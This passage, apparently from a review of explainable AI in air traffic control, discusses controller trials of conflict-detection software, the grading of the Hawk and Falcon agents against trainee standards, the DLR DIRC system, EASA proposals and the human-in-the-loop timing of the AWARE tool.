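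The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives a more favourable account of the same trial, saying it helped confirm that explainability is a key element in developing trust. Valle and colleagues give more weight to reliable results and continued use. The trial didn't compare the software with and without its explanations, so it can't show which view is right.

### TAPAS's conflict trial

Several months later, Spanish controllers used the second prototype to handle recorded 2019 traffic in two upper sectors of the Madrid centre, one sector at a time. Each worked without the planning controller who would normally help, and a pseudo-pilot answered their instructions. The software made predictions 10 minutes ahead, updated them every 30 seconds and suggested changes of altitude, heading or speed, or a direct route to a later waypoint.

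The display listed each conflict in a table with the aircraft involved, their altitudes, the time left, the closest point of approach and a severity rating. A second table ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the conflict. There was no separate explanation of why the learned model ranked one instruction above another. Most of the display was therefore traffic information, which controllers could check against the radar screen.

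The controllers learned to use it quickly and said they needed only the two callsigns, the time left, the predicted separation, the best solution and when the aircraft should return to its route. By default they wanted one solution, with others available on request. A three-dimensional picture of the conflict added nothing useful to the radar screen. The researchers first put the tables on a second screen and later moved them onto the radar display. The controllers found this very useful because they didn't have to look away.

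The controllers said that more information wouldn't necessarily have helped them understand the conflicts, because they often had little time and could rely on experience. Valle and colleagues conclude that users need little or no further explanation for this task. But the controllers had no fuller explanation to try, so their comments show that they were comfortable with the tables but can't establish whether a model explanation would have helped. The trial also didn't measure whether they noticed conflicts sooner with the software.

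Controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with if those solutions solved the conflict. ARTIMATION's experts were more reluctant to accept solutions that weren't their own. Part of the difference may come from the third level of automation, where the software had already given the instruction, so controllers accepted it by doing nothing. A controller who is busy, or who thinks intervening would make matters worse, may let a poor instruction stand.

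Unlike ARTIMATION, TAPAS included runs in which the software malfunctioned, all at the third level of automation. In every one, the controller noticed the problem and resolved the remaining conflicts, as Valle and colleagues had expected from well-trained controllers. They don't report how many runs there were, what went wrong in them or how long the controllers took to notice. If there were six, controllers who miss nearly 40 per cent of such failures could still have caught them all. A sudden loss of advice is also much easier to notice than one plausible instruction based on a wrong rate of climb.

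The controllers were less confident about the third level because they feared that years of monitoring would erode the skills they would need to take over. The trial couldn't test this because it lasted only three days and its participants were working controllers.

### When explanations should appear

Researchers in both projects recommend giving fuller explanations in training and keeping the display simple during live control. ARTIMATION's researchers also recommend explanations for reviewing past decisions. TAPAS participants hardly consulted the details once they understood the software's approach. Many ARTIMATION participants wanted the tools available on demand, especially in complex traffic. Two of ARTIMATION's experts warned that trainees who used the software too early might imitate it before developing their own way of working.

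Valle and colleagues also found that seeing the effect of a solution before accepting it seemed more valuable than an explanation of how the software chose it. A controller could check that a proposed turn keeps two aircraft 8 miles apart and doesn't bring either close to a third. This preview may be the quickest way to catch bad advice, provided the prediction behind it is right. If the software assumes the wrong rate of climb, the preview will contain the same mistake and make the advice look safe.

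Training can't remove that problem, because controllers have to see the assumed figure at the time to notice that it is wrong. Showing it as a single number next to the preview might be enough, and would take far less time to read than a heatmap.

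## Expert assessment and the step to operational use

In a timed experiment, researchers can see that a controller rejected a proposed turn after 12 seconds, but not why. She may have noticed a third aircraft, misread the display or preferred to turn the other flight. Experts who comment on the software as they watch it can give the reason. They also notice faults that nobody planned to measure, such as leaving a safe aircraft on a needless heading for ten minutes. But researchers have no correct answers to check these comments against, and people who have to talk about a display may study it more closely than they would at work.

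Much of the recent work of this kind comes from Project Bluebird, the partnership behind the UK digital twin. The project has an interest in the results because it also develops the software agents being assessed, although working controllers and college instructors made the judgements.

### Thinking aloud about Hawk and Falcon

Procter and colleagues had controllers comment aloud while Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which optimises plans, each ran a simulated sector with the coloured circles and lists of instructions described earlier. The controllers were judging instructions the software had already issued, not warnings or advice.

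The circles were most useful when an agent had marked an aircraft that didn't matter, as Hawk did in the slow catch-up. Controllers had less success when Hawk failed to give an instruction. It kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let the aircraft return to its own route, and the controllers said they didn't understand this "over controlling". A list of past instructions is little help here, because the controllers were puzzled by an instruction Hawk never gave. Explanations of warnings have the same limitation when a detection aid misses a conflict, because there is no warning to explain.

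Hawk works through a decision tree, so a display could in principle show which test kept the aircraft on its heading. Researchers could use the same information to check whether controllers' diagnoses were right, but Procter and colleagues don't report doing so.

Controllers' trust also depended on whether the agents worked to a professional standard. One controller described a growing "negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust a transparent and safe agent if its technique falls short of their own standards. An explanation could lower trust by making poor technique easier to see.

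Controllers have practical reasons to mark an agent down for poor technique, even if it keeps aircraft apart. Needless instructions take up radio time, and late planning leaves less room when something goes wrong. That distrust therefore isn't necessarily badly calibrated, but the study didn't test whether poor technique predicts unsafe instructions later. Its findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues don't say how many controllers took part, and they didn't compare the displays with a version without markings.

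### Grading software like a trainee

Carvell and colleagues turned expert opinion into grades using the standards of NATS's five-month basic course, where instructors grade trainees in six areas. The researchers kept safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination, which here mostly means delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed. They left out communication, because the agents send instructions through software, and human factors, which includes a trainee's attitude and resilience.

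Each agent ran three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, grading every area on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered the reports together and marked each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor can overlook a small isolated slip but may fail a candidate for a pattern of errors. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

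| Agent and test date | Areas marked satisfactory | Areas marked unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan.

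What an expert can add is clearest in the safety grades. Falcon had no losses of separation, but the assessor found several situations in which it had not ensured safety. Hawk also kept aircraft apart, but the comments list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. In the earlier climbing example, B stays safely below A if it climbs at 750 feet a minute. A controller who clears B straight through A's level is relying on that rate, whereas clearing B only to 34,000 feet until the two have passed keeps them at least 1,000 feet apart at any climb rate.

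If researchers had counted only losses of separation, Falcon would have had a perfect score. But the test lasted only 90 minutes, and an agent that averaged two losses an hour would get through that time without one about one time in 20. By judging technique, instructors can find a dangerous habit before it causes a loss of separation.

Hawk improved after the assessor noted in January that some aircraft missed their agreed exit levels and that its plans seemed undeveloped. The developers changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. However, both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so some of the gain may come from fixing faults that those exercises had exposed, and new exercises would be a better test.

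In August the assessor also credited Hawk with forward planning, citing aircraft it had positioned early, although Hawk plans only its next instruction. A good rule applied early may produce the same movements as a plan, so good grades for behaviour don't remove the need to explain how the software works.

The researchers replayed 19 runs, some by trainees and some by software agents, to see whether instructors agreed with each other. At least seven instructors graded each run. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This is far above chance, and grades were about as consistent for the agents as for the trainees.

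A correlation of 0.59 still leaves a good deal of noise in one instructor's grade. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability rises as raters are added, averaging three instructors would raise it to about 0.81:

3 × 0.59 / (1 + 2 × 0.59) = 0.81

The grades assess the agents and don't show whether a display would help a controller catch an unsafe instruction, but the same method could test that. Controllers would handle traffic with a plain warning in some runs and an explanation in others, and three instructors would grade replays that hid the display. If the explanation helps controllers find conflicts sooner, the instructors should see earlier and more cautious action. They might also notice when a controller has stopped scanning the traffic, which a hit rate can't show when the aid is right.

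### What controllers learn from each other

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers' ordinary work in two UK operations rooms, as well as simulator training sessions. They also held discussions of about an hour with 12 controllers and with college instructors.

UK controllers belong to a watch, a group that works the same shift pattern and looks after a set of neighbouring sectors. When an aircraft passes from one sector to the next, the two controllers agree its heading and level, and colleagues consider it bad controlling to deliver it any other way. Each handover therefore gives controllers a little more evidence about a colleague's work. Trainees finish their training on a watch, handling live traffic, so colleagues know them before they qualify. One controller said that trusting familiar colleagues more improved the whole system.

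Controllers learn their tools in much the same way. They watch colleagues use them, pass on tips and discuss why a shortcut works. Watches differ in how they use the same equipment. Procter and Rouncefield call the result "trust contours", meaning that controllers know where a tool is dependable and where it needs checking.

One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool pointed out were never conflicts. Another said that 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on". They may have meant different tools, but both remarks could be true of the same one. For example, a tool might check 100 pairs of aircraft, flag 20 of them, 10 wrongly, and correctly leave the other 80 unflagged. It would be right about 90 per cent of the pairs, although half its warnings were false. The second controller also knew where to be careful, having been "caught out" before.

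A one-day simulation is too short to show that kind of learning. Suppose each controller meets a particular error about once a year. A controller who relies only on their own experience may never see the pattern, but 20 who share their experiences will hear of a case every two or three weeks. Explanations might help such a group more than they help any individual, because a controller who sees that the software used the wrong rate of climb can tell the others what to look for. Or the group might learn the software's weak spots anyway and stop reading the explanations.

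A watch's shared knowledge can also be wrong. Its members might come to dismiss every warning about climbing aircraft, or keep using a workaround after a software update has fixed the fault. Procter and Rouncefield didn't compare controllers' beliefs about their tools with records of false alarms and missed conflicts, so their study can't show how accurate those beliefs are. Researchers could follow one watch through several months of simulator sessions and ask its members after each session which warnings they would doubt. A quicker test would give half the participants a briefing from an experienced user and see whether the explanation still helps them.

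### DLR's digital controller

DLR's Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC) can take over some tasks from the human controller, and the two can change the division of work as they go. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations a controller and DIRC together handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than the maximum currently set for a sector. In a separate announcement, DLR says that European controllers took part in the validation exercises and handled the traffic "safely and efficiently".

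DLR built DIRC and is also the source of the 25 per cent figure. Air traffic control providers and EASA worked with the project, but neither announcement mentions an independent evaluation or gives the number of controllers, the number of separation losses or the results of a comparison without DIRC. If a sector's limit is 40 aircraft an hour, the claim means the pair coped with 50 in at least some runs. Two experienced controllers without DIRC might have managed 45 in a quiet simulator, in which case the software would have added much less than 25 per cent.

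Neither account reports trust ratings from these exercises, or how often controllers accepted or corrected DIRC's mistakes. DLR says that trust depends on more than performance, and that people need clear information about the software's limits, suitable training and a gradual introduction. This advice is sensible and fits the UK field study, but higher traffic can't confirm it, because busy controllers may rely on DIRC whether or not they trust it.

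Slides by Bruder (2024), the project's scientific lead, list workshops in 2023 and 2024 for evaluating DIRC against its requirements. Workshops can show whether the software has the functions people asked for, but not what people do when the software is wrong.

The project did examine trust among pilots. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared a more and a less transparent version of a cockpit assistant for choosing an alternate airport. The more transparent version didn't necessarily raise trust, but it seemed to help pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate, which is the right aim for an explanation display. However, the poster's summary gives no figures, and choosing an airport is a different task from finding a conflict.

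In *Cleared for Takeoff*, a DLR study, Schon used survey answers from 83 controllers to build a model that accounts for 78.5 per cent of the variation in their intention to use AI. Perceived transparency was linked to intention through trust in the technology, and emotion also mattered. The high percentage is less impressive than it looks, because people who feel positive about AI tend to give favourable answers throughout a survey. Like the trust questionnaires discussed earlier, the survey also does not show what controllers would do with a wrong warning.

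### EASA's proposals and what a simulator can show

EASA invited comments until 12 August 2026 on its newest guidance, a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. Concept papers are not binding. Separately, EASA has taken a step towards binding rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the subjects they cover and reports that a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation regulations, which EASA says include those on air traffic management and controller licensing. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September as still moving towards requirements for specific parts of aviation. None of these proposals yet obliges anyone to test an explanation display on controllers.

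Test teams can still use EASA's existing definition of explainability, quoted earlier. Simulators are well suited to testing its requirements for detail and timing. A team can vary how long an explanation is and when it appears, then see how much time controllers have left to act, provided the traffic runs at normal speed and the radio is busy.

Researchers can test understanding by asking controllers what the software would do if one aircraft climbed more slowly. Ratings of how clear the display seems cannot replace this test. Relevance is harder to test, but a relevant explanation should at least help controllers distinguish correct warnings from false ones planted by the researchers.

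To learn how often the explanation will be wrong in service, researchers need to test it on recorded traffic and then monitor it after the display enters use. They can't learn this from the errors planted in the experiment, because they chose those errors themselves.

EASA also warned in 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A conflict tool from the European AWARE project shows why. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's two modes and matches them to EASA's automation Levels 2A and 2B. At Level 2A, the software reports conflicts and proposes manoeuvres, and the controller makes every decision. At Level 2B, the software shows the controller a manoeuvre for a set period, initially 30 seconds, and then carries it out itself, though the controller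 remains responsible.

The tool allows for reading time by checking each manoeuvre with three start times: immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. It labels the manoeuvre conflict-free only if all three checks find no conflict. But all three use the same trajectory predictions, so any error in those predictions carries into every check.

Pérez-Castán and colleagues are also unclear about what happens when the controller doesn't answer. In one passage the software acts once the response period ends, and in another it acts only if the controller accepts. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 4 nautical miles in 30 seconds, and a controller may spend all of that time talking to another pilot. If silence counts as consent, the controller would be responsible for an instruction that nobody had checked. Pérez-Castán and colleagues leave the operational and regulatory feasibility of both modes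 to future work. A simulator test could settle part of that question by planting unsafe manoeuvres during radio calls and counting how many of them the controllers stop in time.
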